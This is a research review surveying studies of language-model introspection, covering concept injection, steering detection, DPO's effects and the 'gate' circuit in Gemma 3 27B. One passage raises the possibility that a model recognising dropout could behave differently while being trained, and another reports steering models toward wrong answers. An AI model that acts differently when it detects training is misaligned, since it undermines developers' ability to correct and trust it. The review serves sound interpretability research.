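Macar and colleagues added 450 words to Lindsey's original 50 and asked Lindsey's question 100 times for each word. They injected each concept at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4, the setting where Gemma most often both detected and named it. As in the Claude study, another model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as failures.

Gemma claimed detection in 38.2% of injection trials and in none of the control trials. When it claimed detection, it named the right concept 47% of the time for concepts it rarely detected and 66% for those it nearly always detected. These rates imply that it detected and named the concept in roughly 18% to 25% of injection trials, close to Claude's 20%.

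Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It detected garlic in every trial and chocolate in 99%, but never silk, mirrors or irony. Unlike Opus 4.1, Gemma generally detected vivid, concrete words most often. When "irony" was injected, Gemma denied having an injected thought and then compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke".

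The absence of false positives also depends on the trial number announced in each prompt. Macar and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 10, and some higher numbers cause false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma report a thought about apples when there is no injection.

They also tried seven versions of the prompt:

| Prompt | What it tells or asks the model | Result in Gemma |
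|---|---|---|
| Original | Half of the trials contain an injection | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | If it detects nothing, it can discuss any concept it likes | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Sceptical | Only 20% of trials contain an injection, so it should be cautious | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | It earns a reward for detection but a penalty for mentioning any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
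| Structured | It must answer in a fixed format | Detection mostly disappears |
| Unprompted | Does it notice anything unusual? | Less detection, more false positives |
| Hints | Injections feel like strong associations | Less detection, more false positives |

The alternative prompt repeats Lindsey's check that the model doesn't claim to detect an injection just so it can discuss the concept. The anti-reward prompt makes this check stricter by penalising any mention of a concept. Gemma passed both checks. Qwen3-235B gave similar results but was able to follow the fixed format.

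Macar and colleagues call the ability "behaviorally robust". That seems fair for changes in incentive, but three of the seven wordings made Gemma's reports much worse. The conversation's format also mattered. Gemma still detected some injections, without false positives, when the researchers removed the role labels or asked the "user" character instead of the assistant. It gave false reports when they recast the conversation as a story about an AI or a dialogue between Alice and Bob.

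### From pretraining to preference training

Without post-training, Gemma couldn't distinguish injection trials from control trials. It claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and in 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4.

Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B to find out when this changes. The Allen Institute publishes versions of this model saved after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, after preference training and after a final round of reinforcement learning. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt. It makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

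The pretrained OLMo often claimed to detect an injection whether or not there was one. After supervised fine-tuning, it claimed detection 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since an injection can garble a reply, which the judge then counts as a denial. After DPO, false positives fell to nearly zero, and the model claimed detection 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one.

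Macar and colleagues then retrained the supervised version in several ways, each time on the same 5,000 pairs from OLMo's public preference data:

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate | Detects and names the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| A different method that also contrasts the two replies | +14.3 | 6.8% |
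| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Supervised training on the better replies | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| DPO with better and worse swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The contrast between a better and a worse reply seems to matter most. Training on the better replies alone doesn't help, and neither does training on pairs with random labels. The subject of the pairs matters much less, as the model still told the trials apart after the researchers removed any one subject, such as code, maths or safety. Training on multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9 points, although safety pairs alone gave an uncertain +3.8.

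Compared with supervised training on the better replies, DPO increased the difference between detection and false positives by about 28 points, but it raised the share of correct reports, shown in the table's last column, by only 2.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false positives.

DPO also explains little of Gemma's ability. When Macar and colleagues applied it to the pretrained Gemma, the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 in Google's released version. They suspect Google's post-training includes other stages or data that they couldn't replicate.

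### A new ability or a firmer "no"?

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested the same OLMo versions with meaningless disturbances. While the model read a sentence, they either added random noise to its activations or set a random share of them to zero. They then asked the model whether anyone had applied a perturbation.

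The pretrained OLMo detected disturbances no better than chance. After supervised fine-tuning, it said "yes" more often as the disturbance got stronger, and DPO then made "yes" less frequent at every strength. DPO also made OLMo more likely to say "no" to questions it couldn't know the answer to, such as whether the experimenter's coin had landed on heads, but didn't change its answers to questions whose correct answer was "yes". Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raises the model's threshold for saying "yes" without making it less sensitive.

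This result places the start of detection one training stage earlier than Macar's group does. The studies don't strictly conflict, since one used noise in every layer and a forced choice, while the other used concept vectors at one layer and free replies. But the result suggests that DPO may mainly teach the model to say "no" when in doubt.

A higher threshold for claiming detection can't by itself explain what Macar and colleagues found. If a model claims detection about 42% of the time with or without an injection, raising the threshold will lower both rates equally. But a more confident "no" could explain the result if injection weakens whatever answer the model is confident in, as Sridharan proposed for several open models.

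Suppose a disturbance halves the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no". In a pretrained model with a gap of −0.3, the chance of "yes" rises only from 43% to 46%. If DPO moves the gap to −4, the same disturbance raises the chance from 2% to 12%. The model would appear to detect injections, though it had only learned to say "no" more firmly. Measuring the logits of each OLMo version on factual questions as well would test this, but Macar's group doesn't report such a comparison.

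In either case, an injection leaves a trace that the model can use before any post-training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that the pretrained OLMo 3 32B, at its best setting, correctly identified 89.6% of the time which of nine sentences they had disturbed. They note that this is a different task and doesn't test the claim about DPO.

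A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggested that post-training might connect an existing trace of the injection to what the model reports. The commenter drew a comparison with their earlier work on Yi-1.5-9B. That model's activations distinguished sensitive content, but nothing connected this detection to its behaviour, and it didn't censor its answers.

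### The gate circuit

Macar and colleagues looked for this connection inside Gemma. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. When they replaced the output of the MLP in layer 45 with its average from trials without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest effect of any component.

They then used transcoders, trained substitutes for MLPs that break their computation into many separate features. The circuit they propose works as follows:

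1. The injected vector activates a very large number of "evidence carrier" features, most of them in the layers just after the injection. Their activity rises with injection strength. Some are specific to a topic, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others normally respond to interjections and similar turns in informal text.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61. The most important gate is normally active just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "a resounding NO".
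3. Without an injection, the gates are highly active and raise the logit of "no". Adding a concept vector lowers their activity, and so does subtracting one.
4. If the gates become quiet enough, "no" loses its lead and Gemma reports an injected thought.

To test the circuit, the researchers left the injection on but reset up to 200 gates to their values from trials without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that most directly promote "yes" made no real difference. Gemma therefore seems to answer "yes" because its default "no" weakens, rather than because something directly promotes "yes".

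The evidence is much more spread out among the carriers. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Resetting them also roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, which supports the proposed link between the two groups.

Naming the injected concept relies mostly on parts of the model other than the gates. When the researchers wrote the claim of detection for Gemma, it named the concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% with the gates reset. This fits the separation between detection and naming that Lederman and Mahowald found in larger models.

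Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors just point in a "yes" direction. They took pairs of well-detected concepts, subtracted each vector from the other, and injected the two differences separately. If a single direction caused the "yes", at most one of the two injections could produce it. Both did for 23.3% of the pairs. The length of a concept vector also barely predicted how often Gemma detected it.

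These results count against a simple yes-bias. They are weaker evidence against the idea that injection weakens confident answers, because a circuit in which many kinds of disturbance suppress a default "no" is close to a mechanism for that effect. The gates also respond to "no" in ordinary text, so an injection might suppress them when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat. Sridharan found that injection made a Gemma model of the same size less sure of obvious truths. Macar and colleagues don't report what the gates do on such questions. If injection suppresses them there too, the circuit isn't specific to introspection.

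Other parts of the circuit also remain unexplained:

- **Attention.** No single attention head matters much, and removing a whole attention layer changes little, yet attention layers together seem to help carry the signal.
- **Differences between concepts.** Gemma detects trees 97% of the time and monuments never. The main gate stays more active for poorly detected concepts, but its activity correlates with detection at only −0.23.
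- **Origin.** The gates barely respond to injection in the pretrained Gemma, but Macar and colleagues didn't find out how post-training creates the response. They also measured the pretrained model with a transcoder trained on the finished one, which may fit it less well.
- **Other models.** The analysis needs good transcoders, which few open models have. A similar default "no" might explain the fading "yes" signal that *Latent Introspection* found in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but nobody has traced that circuit.

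### Making Gemma readier to report

At strength 2, weakening Gemma's refusal behaviour raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

Macar and colleagues also used DPO to train five models to affirm inner states rather than deny them. In each of about 1,000 pairs, the preferred reply said that the model has something that plays the same role as a human feeling, and the other reply denied it. At strength 2, this training improved detection in all five models and kept false positives near zero. Training for an emotional writing style instead produced many false positives, and training for a more tentative style had no effect, so the improvement depended on the content of the replies, not just their tone.

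OLMo gained the least from both changes. That may be why Fornasiere and colleagues found no sign that OLMo had specifically learned to deny perturbations. Learned denial may matter more in Gemma.

The largest gain came from a single trained vector of 5,376 numbers. The researchers added this "bias vector" at one layer on every trial, whether or not they also injected a concept. They trained it on 400 concepts so that Gemma would say "Yes" and name the concept after an injection, and say "No" otherwise. On 100 new concepts, the best version raised detection by 74.7 points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives. Adding 74.7 points to the 38.2% detection rate in the main experiment would exceed 100%, so the comparison must use settings at which Gemma originally did worse.

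The bias vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether there is an injection. That information must come from the rest of the model. This is good evidence that Gemma already distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one internally more often than its answers showed.

The vector seems to work partly by making Gemma readier to say "yes". It contains a component that promotes "yes", and the main gate is less active when the vector is present. It doesn't improve self-knowledge in general, and some related abilities got worse:

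| Test | Without the bias vector | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that someone else wrote part of its reply | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer (MMLU) | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer (GPQA, harder science questions) | 44.6% | 19.4% |

Its replies on these tests also became about half as long. Macar and colleagues blame the short, confident answers they used as training targets.

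### Fine-tuning seven models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models much more heavily, fine-tuning seven open models with LoRA on 500 concepts. They injected each concept's vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The training data also included trials without an injection, trials with random noise, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. The table shows results for six of the models on 121 new concepts.

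| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct naming after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. The rates before training are much lower than Gemma 3 27B's 38.2%, but an injection at one token is also harder to detect than one that lasts the whole reply.

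The DeepSeek result is less certain than it looks in the table. A LessWrong post about the method, *Training models to detect activation steering*, reports that training raised DeepSeek-7B's detection from 1.2% to 95% and its correct naming from 0.4% to 85%, while false positives fell from 6.7% to zero. For what appears to be the same model, the paper reports only 50.0% detection and 38.9% correct naming. The paper's figures are averages over five training runs, so they are probably more reliable.

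Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that a model should be able to learn this task easily. If activations vary in a roughly bell-shaped way from prompt to prompt, the detectability of an injection is

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where α is the injection strength, v is the concept vector and Σ describes the normal variation. In one dimension, this is just the size of the injection divided by the usual spread. If activations normally vary by about 3 and the injection adds 6, the ratio is 2. The best detector is then a weighted sum of the activations, which a transformer can compute easily. As the formula predicts, detection in Gemma 2 9B rose steeply, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

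The trained detector is also quite narrow, recognising vectors made in a certain way rather than unusual activations in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors by ten other methods and scaled them all to the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected at least 89% of those most similar in direction to the training vectors, but only 1% of those from principal component analysis and none of the random ones.

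In the trained Gemma 2 9B, the layers after the injection gradually turned the disturbances from different concepts toward one shared direction, which the model then reported as an injection. The model had no small circuit like the one in Gemma 3 27B. The untrained model transformed the disturbances almost as regularly, but the resulting direction didn't trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirects an existing computation instead of building a new one.

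Training had serious side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the LoRA add-on by a tenth raised it to only 33.2%. Detecting steering also didn't help the models resist it. The researchers succeeded in steering Gemma 2 9B toward wrong answers 39.6% of the time after training, compared with 14.1% before.

### Introspection fine-tuning

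Hahami and colleagues, who had found only a general shift toward "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B, trained models on a task they couldn't solve by saying "yes" more often. In this method, which they call introspection fine-tuning, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and trained the model to give that sentence's number. Every training example contained an injection, so the training taught models to locate one but not to recognise when there was none.

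| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Best setting before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The accuracy figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths, including some at which almost no model succeeded. The two larger models could already locate every injection at their best setting, so training only widened the range of settings at which they succeeded. The 1B model apparently learned to do something it couldn't do before.

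Varying the injection layer during training helped the 1B model reach 60.6%, compared with 28.2% when the layer was fixed. Training on concept vectors also worked far better than training on random noise, which brought the 1B model to only 14.9% and didn't help the larger models at all.

Hahami and colleagues also report that training transferred to a second task, in which the model has to say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Llama 1B's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%, so the average only went from below chance to about chance. Accuracy in the model's best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence of transfer.

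### Does training reveal an ability or install one?

In Gemma 3 27B, these training methods most likely revealed a sensitivity to injections that was already there. OLMo's preference pairs, which come from ordinary assistant training, and the pairs about machine feelings contain no injections. They couldn't have taught a model what an injection does to its activations, but training on either set improved detection. The bias vector was trained on injections, but it is too simple to detect them on its own. The sensitivity may still reflect a "no" answer that is easily disrupted, rather than introspection.

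The fine-tuned small models are a different case. Qwen 2.5 7B started at 0.6%, and its training included thousands of labelled injections and could change every layer, which is enough to build a detector. Gemma 2 9B's preference for one family of vectors also looks more like a newly learned skill than a general sense of disturbance, even if the detector relies on transformations that the model already performed before fine-tuning.

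A separate trained program can also identify concepts injected into a model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes decoders that read another model's activations and answer questions about them. Given activations from Llama 3.1 8B with an injected concept, the decoders named relevant concepts much more often than Llama did when asked about itself, even though their training had included no injections. The activations therefore contain enough information for a trained decoder to do this, and fine-tuning a model to report injections may build a similar decoder into it, so a high score after training doesn't show that the model had privileged access beforehand.

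If training revealed a general ability to introspect, training a model on one introspective task should improve its performance on others. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model until it detected every injection and named 84% of the concepts. Training on detection alone did little to improve naming, and neither kind of training did much to improve the model's control of its own concept representations.

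## Locating an injection and telling it apart from unusual text

A general push toward "yes" can't help a model pass a forced-choice test, such as identifying which of ten sentences received an injection. Guessing gives 10% accuracy. Adding the same amount to all ten logits doesn't change which one is highest. A bias toward answering "1" doesn't help either, as long as the researcher injects equally often at every position. Success on a test of this kind made Godet less sceptical.

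The remaining shortcut is that an injection may simply make a sentence stand out, and a model that has to name a sentence may pick that one regardless of the question.

### Ten sentences, one injection

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026), a revision of their 2025 paper, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B. They drew ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", from a pool of 100 and injected a concept into each sentence in turn. The text was the same in all ten runs, so it gave no clue to the injection's location. They also wrote the start of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to supply the sentence number.

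With the injection at layer 2 and a strength of 5, Llama identified the right sentence 88% of the time. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 and no better than guessing from layer 11 onward. Accuracy was high only in a narrow range of settings, which explains the same model's low average before fine-tuning in the group's later study.

In a second test, Hahami's group injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths, so that a preference for one sentence would cancel out. Guessing would give 50%. At layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time for strengths of 7 and 3, and 73% of the time for 6 and 2. In layers 15 to 30, it averaged 47%.

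To explain the difference between layers, Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 into one of five sentences and followed the effect through the model. In every trial, all 32 heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most strongly toward the altered sentence. The answer took longer to form. With the logit lens, the correct number ranked first in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance itself faded. They conclude that a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. Part of the drop may also occur because activations tend to grow with depth, which makes an injection of fixed strength relatively weaker.

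They point out that this account needs no special mechanism for introspection, only the attention that handles ordinary text. It also fits the shortcut, since the altered sentence draws attention and the model answers with the number next to it.

### Disturbances that mean nothing

Fornasiere and colleagues tested for this shortcut. They showed two sentences to eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, disturbed the activations for one sentence with random noise or dropout, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. Dropout sets each number in an activation to zero with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average the same. Neither disturbance represents a concept, so neither can produce the right answer by steering the model toward a word. All the models reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. Most still reached 90% when the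 disturbed sentence was only three tokens long.

As a control, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would be right half the time. Every model answered more than 95% of these questions correctly over a range of disturbance strengths at which it could also locate the disturbed sentence.

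This rules out a strong bias toward choosing the disturbed sentence, but perhaps not a weak one. The question about animals has an obvious answer, which a weak bias wouldn't change. The question "Which sentence was perturbed?" gives the model no other basis for choosing, so a weak bias could determine the answer. A better control would be a question the model has no way to answer, such as which sentence the experimenter wrote first. Fornasiere and colleagues used such questions in their yes-or-no test, but not here. They also checked whether the disturbed sentence was merely less probable under the model, and for most models this didn't explain the results.

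They also asked models which of the two disturbances they had applied. Salience doesn't help here, because both disturbances make a sentence stand out. Six of the eight models showed no clear ability to tell them apart. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout", but its accuracy rose as the disturbance got stronger, from 95.8% to 99.0% for dropout and from 4.4% to 14.5% for noise. Its overall accuracy at full strength was still only about 57%. When the labels were the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it had no such preference and correctly chose "jitter" up to 86.7% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B also improved with strength for both disturbances. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern in either model.

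When the prompt included labelled examples, most of the eight models learned to tell the disturbances apart, and three averaged above 75%. The two Qwen models learned less well from examples with swapped labels. Fornasiere and colleagues can't explain how a model connects the word "dropout" with the effect of dropout on itself, especially since the developers' reports don't mention either disturbance in these models' training. They see a possible safety problem because some developers use dropout only during training, so a model that recognises it might behave differently while being trained.

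### Whether and where

The test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* lets the model say that nothing happened, which the tests so far did not. The prompt lists ten single words, and the model must give the position of the altered word or answer "none". The researchers used six answer formats, including digits, letters and shuffled labels.

| Model | Right position after an injection, average | Range over the six formats | Answers "none" without an injection |
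|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 44.5% to 65.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 27.2% to 71.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 39.0% to 84.2% | 87.8% |

These rates are for easy concepts, because the researchers searched each model's English vocabulary for the 300 words it located best and tested it on 100 of those. The injections were also early, at the first layer in Llama and Gemma and the fourth in Qwen, and strong, with vectors three to six times as long as the activation they altered.

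Locating an injection depends largely on two groups of attention heads. The 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. To separate these roles, the researchers ran each prompt twice, with the injection at a different position each time. They then copied the gate heads' outputs from the first run and the router heads' outputs from the second into a run without an injection. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal outputs made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried a position.

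This resembles the circuit in Gemma 3 27B, where a default "no" has to weaken before the model reports a thought. But a few attention heads matter a great deal here, while no single head mattered much in that circuit. The difference makes sense because only attention can carry information about position from one token to another.

The study also suggests why models find some concepts and miss others. Attention heads compare a vector called a query with the keys of earlier tokens. Concepts that the models located well changed the gate heads' keys only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as poorly located ones did, but the heads' queries were 1.2 to 1.8 times as sensitive to those changes. A concept may therefore go unreported mainly because the heads' queries are not very sensitive to its direction.

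With random vectors of the same length, Qwen named the right position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in 0%. The researchers take these low rates as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But the comparison isn't fair, because they had selected the concepts for high accuracy and hadn't selected the random vectors at all. Llama also did better than guessing. It named a position in 24.9% of these trials, and if the injection had no influence on its choice, a tenth of those answers would have been right, or 2.5% of trials.

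OLMo 3 32B, another open model, locates random vectors well. It scored 89.6% in the test by Rubin and colleagues, where half of the injections were random vectors and the other half were concept vectors. Even if it located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. The injections covered whole sentences, though, and "none" wasn't a possible answer.

### How easy the location is to find

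To test how hard the task is, Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to identify the altered sentence from OLMo's activations at the last token of the prompt. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
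| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even an untrained network carries a trace of the injection forward. In three networks with random parameters and no question in the prompt, a probe identified the sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens of text, compared with 10.9% when there was no injection. So pretraining doesn't have to create the signal, but the model does have to learn to use it to answer. Fornasiere's group found that OLMo 3.1 32B located disturbances better than chance before any post-training, and that every later version exceeded 95%. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task without any broader access to its own computation, which seems right.

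The depth of the injection is another reason for caution. OLMo's 89.6% came from an injection at layer 0, and one of the same strength at layer 6 gave only 37.7%. The best results in the other concept-injection studies also came from the first few layers, where an activation is still close to a representation of the word itself. A large injection there may affect later layers much as a nonexistent word would, and the model could find it as it would find a misprint. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* partly checks this by replacing one of the ten words with the concept word and injecting nothing. The models named that position only 1% to 11% of the time. But one more word in a list of unrelated words isn't strange, so this doesn't test whether models would react to strange text.

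Ferrara found that models without fine-tuning answered at chance, even though the intervention was detectable from their activations. A probe on the altered layer separated real interventions from sham runs 95.8% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B, and a probe a few layers later made no errors in either model. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B classified all 100 interventions and all 100 sham runs correctly, so it was possible to pass the test. When asked which layer had changed, the models without fine-tuning mostly said they couldn't tell, and only 88 of 1,184 replies contained a number.

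Ferrara's conclusion that current open models can't introspect on this kind of event is too broad for a study of models with at most 15 billion parameters. The depth of the interventions might also explain much of the contrast with the localisation studies. Ferrara's main interventions were at layer 16, about halfway through most of these models, where Hahami's group also found nothing in Llama. Naming a layer is also a stranger task than naming a sentence, because layers don't appear in the text.

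### Thoughts that come from the prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection contain anything unusual, so a model that only detects something odd would score as well as one that recognises an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separated the two by adding trials with no injection, whose prompts began by telling the model that it is "obsessed" with a concept and must bring it up in every response. The table shows how often three of their models claimed an injected thought when they could only answer that there was one or that there wasn't.

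| Model | Nothing unusual | Real injection | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B looked more like Claude, with few false positives and a fair detection rate, but they too classified text-only trials as injections.

With just two answers available, "injected" isn't an unreasonable description of a prompt that plants an obsession. The researchers therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of two wordings:

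| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported interference in 78% of injection trials, but its answers were split almost evenly between injection and a manipulated prompt. It showed some ability to tell them apart. Of its reports of interference, 52% named "injection" after a real injection, compared with 38% after a manipulated prompt. However, the rates varied widely between concepts, and with the other wording Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection". Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing", and Llama 3.1 8B distinguished the two kinds of interference at close to chance.

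This result may not be a failure of introspection. A model needs no self-knowledge to answer correctly in the text-only trials, because the prompt contains an instruction to talk about rivers, yet Llama 70B recognised the manipulation less often than chance. It may have misunderstood the question, or it may have taken the text for an ordinary instruction, which would explain why it so often answered "nothing". The two kinds of interference also differ in strength. Gemma reacted more than four times as often to the text as to the injection, so its answers may mostly reflect which one was easier to notice.

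### Noticing something odd and representing one's own state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel use the experiment to support a broader distinction between using internal states and introspecting on them. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its internal states, but nobody would call that introspection. Introspection in their strong sense requires a second-order state, meaning a state about another of the model's states, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". Noticing that something is odd could be a first-order reaction, like that of the simple program that prints a message whenever activations get too large.

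The three-way test can't show which of these a model has, as the researchers acknowledge. A model might fail because it recognises that its processing is abnormal but doesn't know whether text or an injection caused this. Another might pass by learning the signature of an injection without representing its own state at all. The researchers also suggest that a representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various kinds of abnormality, so reacting to both injections and strange prompts might be a sign of such a representation rather than evidence against it.

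The experiment does support the narrower claim that a good score on a test with two possible answers doesn't show that a model recognises injections in particular. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* accepts anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection, so the remaining dispute is partly about what "introspection" should mean.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also examines tasks that models can solve from the text alone, without introspection. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a classifier sorted Llama's activations on short moral stories into two groups, and Llama learned from examples to predict the group of a new story. But the groups largely matched whether the action in the story was wrong, which Llama can judge from the text. When Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, so that the groups no longer had a clear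 meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group. In a variant without moral labels, a probe given only the input words predicted the groups as well as Llama did.

They found the same problem in a task about conflicts between a model's memory and statements in the prompt. A probe given only two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", did at least as well as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. These results show that the tasks don't require access to activations, but the models may still have it. A model might be able to read meaningful directions in its activations but not the arbitrary one that shuffled labels produce.

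### The disagreement over Qwen2.5-72B

Qwen2.5-72B is the one model on which two groups reported nearly opposite results. It never claimed an injected thought after a real injection in the two-answer test above, whereas vgel's group measured balanced accuracies of 79% to 94% when the prompt included a document. The setups have little in common:

| | *Can LLMs Introspect?* | vgel's group |
|---|---|---|
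| Layers | One at a time, 12 tried between 2 and 79 | 26 to 53, all at once |
| Injected text | "Trial 1: What do you detect?" | The whole first turn, with any document |
| Injection during the question | On | Off |
| Measure | The answer the model gives | Probability of "yes" |
| Without a document | No detection | 55% balanced accuracy |

The injections in *Can LLMs Introspect?* covered far fewer tokens and may also have been too weak. The researchers scaled each concept vector to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 8. For the two-answer test, they list the best setting as layer 2 and strength 1, the first and weakest of their 60 combinations, as one would expect if none of them had produced any detection. The model did show some sensitivity with three answers and the second wording, claiming some kind of interference in about 8% of injection trials and in no control trials.

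The obvious next experiment is to keep vgel's wording and vary only how many tokens receive the injection.

### Seen or injected?

Lindsey also tested whether Claude confuses an injected concept with a sentence it has read. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with images on six open vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. They asked each model what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was, and they injected a concept while it answered. A trial succeeded if the model reported a thought and named it correctly without also claiming to see it.

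With a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B succeeded in 34.7% of trials. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection and never reported a random vector. The best layer was 37, which Macar's group had also used in this model. When the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind, the same injection produced the concept 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% under equally strict scoring in the main task. This counts against the view that a steered model names the concept only because the vector makes it say the word. The control isn't perfect, because a model that may say any word could have a strong favourite that the injection would have to overcome, as Qwen3-235B does with "apple".

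None of the other five models showed this advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of injected concepts and 9.3% of random vectors, but named the right concept only 3.3% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald describe this pattern, in which detection doesn't depend on content, in larger text models.

Gemma also did worse when the grey image was replaced with a picture of some other object. Detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and the success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Stronger injections made Gemma mistake the concept for something in the picture more often. With the grey image, it claimed to see the injected object in 22.7% of trials at the usual strength and in 51% at twice that strength. Injections also affected captions of real photographs, and in one condition 87% of these captions mentioned an object that wasn't there.

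Gemma made the opposite mistake when nothing had been injected. With a reworded prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues count these as false reports. They resemble Gemma's response to the text about an obsession, because in both cases the input evoked a concept and Gemma attributed it to the experimenter.

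## How the injection setup changes the result

Three groups of researchers told Gemma 3 27B that it might have an injected thought. The model reported one after 38.2% of injections in the first group's test, 44.7% in the second's and 10.9% in the third's. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from how the groups ran the test. The table gives the main settings of these three tests and seven others.

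"Raw" means the researchers did not rescale the concept vector after subtraction. "Unit" means they scaled it to length 1, and "relative" means they scaled it to a multiple of the activation's length. A dash marks a setting specified only in the write-up's code.

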